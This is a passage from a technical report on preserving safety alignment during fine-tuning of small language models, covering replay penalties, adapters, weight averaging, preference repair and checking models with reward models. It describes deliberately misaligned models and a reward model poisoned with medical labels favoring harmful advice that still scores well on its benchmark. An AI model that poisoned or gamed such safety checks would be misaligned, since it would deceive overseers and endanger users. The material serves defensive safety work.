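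The penalty blocked learning because it applied to the task examples themselves. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, describe a method called Dark Experience Replay that penalizes change only on stored safety prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $z$ holds the aligned model's raw output scores for a refusal, and $f_\theta(x)$ holds the current model's. Fine-tuning can change the model's responses to billing questions but not to requests for malware. In tests on three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, this method balanced safety and task performance better than five other methods for preventing forgetting, including weight penalties and merging. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) narrows the idea by limiting changes only in the scores of tokens tied to safety, and reports similar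 or better safety than existing methods with no loss in task performance.

A team can also reduce drift by training on the model's own answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that forgetting increases with the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning matched the task performance of supervised fine-tuning with less divergence because it trains on the model's own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, but also found that training on the model's own answers reduces forgetting. Fraser and colleagues found the same benefit for safety when they replaced human-written answers with the Llama model's own. A team could have the aligned model write several answers to each task prompt, then train on those that a person approves or that pass a test.

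### Adapters and weight averaging

Low-rank adapters are not enough by themselves to protect alignment, although they are sometimes thought to protect it because they change the weights in fewer directions. Farn and colleagues used a rank of only 8, and Llama still went from 0% to 30% on AdvBench. Adapters seem more useful for adding safety than for preserving it. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) proposes using them for safety training that would otherwise weaken a model's reasoning.

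SafeLoRA, a modified adapter, uses the difference in weights between an aligned model and its pretrained version to estimate which directions matter for safety. After fine-tuning, it projects layers that have moved too far from those directions back onto them. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests with Llama 8B on math, it cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was 4 points less accurate than the ordinary adapter and gave more harmful answers (6.7% compared with 3.6%).

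Averaging has worked better. Farn and colleagues averaged each fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, with harmful answers measured on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The aligned model answered 1.2% of them harmfully.

| Task | Task score: aligned, tuned, averaged | Harmful answers: tuned, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 61.3, 67.8, 69.2 | 12.4%, 6.4% |
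| Medical conversations | 52.4, 57.1, 57.4 | 38.9%, 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6, 74.2, 75.3 | 11.7%, 4.3% |
| Tool use | 89.8, 89.9, 92.7 | 3.5%, 2.4% |

The averaged model was safer and slightly better at every task, and recovered most of the lost ability to follow instructions. But it never became quite as safe as the aligned model. Farn and colleagues chose the mixture by task score alone, and with two other merging methods this left harmful answers at 23% to 24% on the medical task. A team should also test safety when choosing the mixture.

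*SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers and reports better trade-offs than other defenses on four models. However, it needs a separate model fine-tuned on safety data, and its tests cover direct harmful requests but not jailbreaks.

### A second preference stage

A team can also repair the model afterwards with a short round of preference training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) deliberately misaligned models and tried to restore them with several methods. DPO usually recovered the most safety, but it made the models less useful. It was not the best method for models misaligned with LoRA or its memory-saving variant QLoRA, which matters because most small teams fine-tune that way. Restoring a deliberately misaligned model may be harder than correcting the drift from harmless data.

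The pairs for this stage can be inexpensive. For each prompt outside the task, the original aligned model can supply the chosen answer and the fine-tuned model the rejected one, after someone checks that the original model's answer is better. The pairs should include ordinary questions as well as dangerous ones, or the model may learn to refuse too often. This method is a reasonable guess that no published work has tested.

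Few studies compare all these remedies directly. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) found no earlier study of 1B to 2B models that tested preference optimization, safety examples and merging on the same benchmark. Adding about 5% general examples during training and averaging the weights afterwards take the least work, so it makes sense to try them first. A second preference stage is worth the extra work if safety is still too low.

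### Checking the model before and after

The team should write its test prompts before fine-tuning and run them on the original and fine-tuned models with the same system prompt and sampling settings. The set should include held-out task prompts, ordinary chat requests, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

A reward model can score both answers to each prompt, and the new answer's score minus the old one's is the change in reward. Independent tests then cover the same behavior in another way. Suppose the results are as follows:

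| Prompts | Number | Average change in reward | Independent test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | 500 | +1.2 | Correct answers rise from 71% to 84% |
| Ordinary chat | 300 | −0.1 | People prefer the new answer 49% of the time |
| Harmful requests | 150 | −2.0 | Harmful answers rise from 2 to 18 |
| Harmless but alarming | 50 | +0.3 | Refusals fall from 5 to 2 |

The average reward over all 1,000 prompts rises by 0.29 even though the third row shows damage, so the team has to report each group separately. If 17 harmful requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one and 1 went the other way, the net change of 16 is nearly four times its standard error of √18, or 4.2. The team would need a second training run with a different seed to confirm a smaller change, because Fraser and colleagues' results varied so much.

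If a model's measured safety changes suddenly, someone should read its answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring perplexity to catch incoherent replies, such as the single letters that Llama Guard misjudged. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability.

Even with separate groups, a reward model can fail to detect several kinds of damage. One trained mostly for helpfulness may score a detailed harmful answer above a short refusal. Before relying on the reward model, the team can test for this by having it score a refusal and a harmful answer to each dangerous request. A scalar reward model also scores long calculations and code poorly, so those skills need automatic tests. Because it scores only the finished text, it can't measure the loss of calibration that Hu and colleagues found. Measuring that loss requires questions with known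 answers and the fine-tuned model's own probabilities.

This check should use a reward model that the team hasn't adapted to the same domain. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 8B on 1,000 medical pairs whose labels favored harmful advice. Before this training, the model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test pairs, which covered eight kinds of advice, from medicine to home repair. Afterwards, it scored the harmful answer higher in 88% of them. Its RewardBench 2 score fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, so a team relying on that benchmark could easily have accepted it.

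Training on harmless pairs also made the reward model somewhat worse. After training on pairs where both medical answers were sound and the labels favored the politer one, it preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of all test pairs and 22% of the medical ones. The average gap between sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3. A policy that started giving bad medical advice would lose far less reward under this adapted model than under the original, so the original is better for the check.
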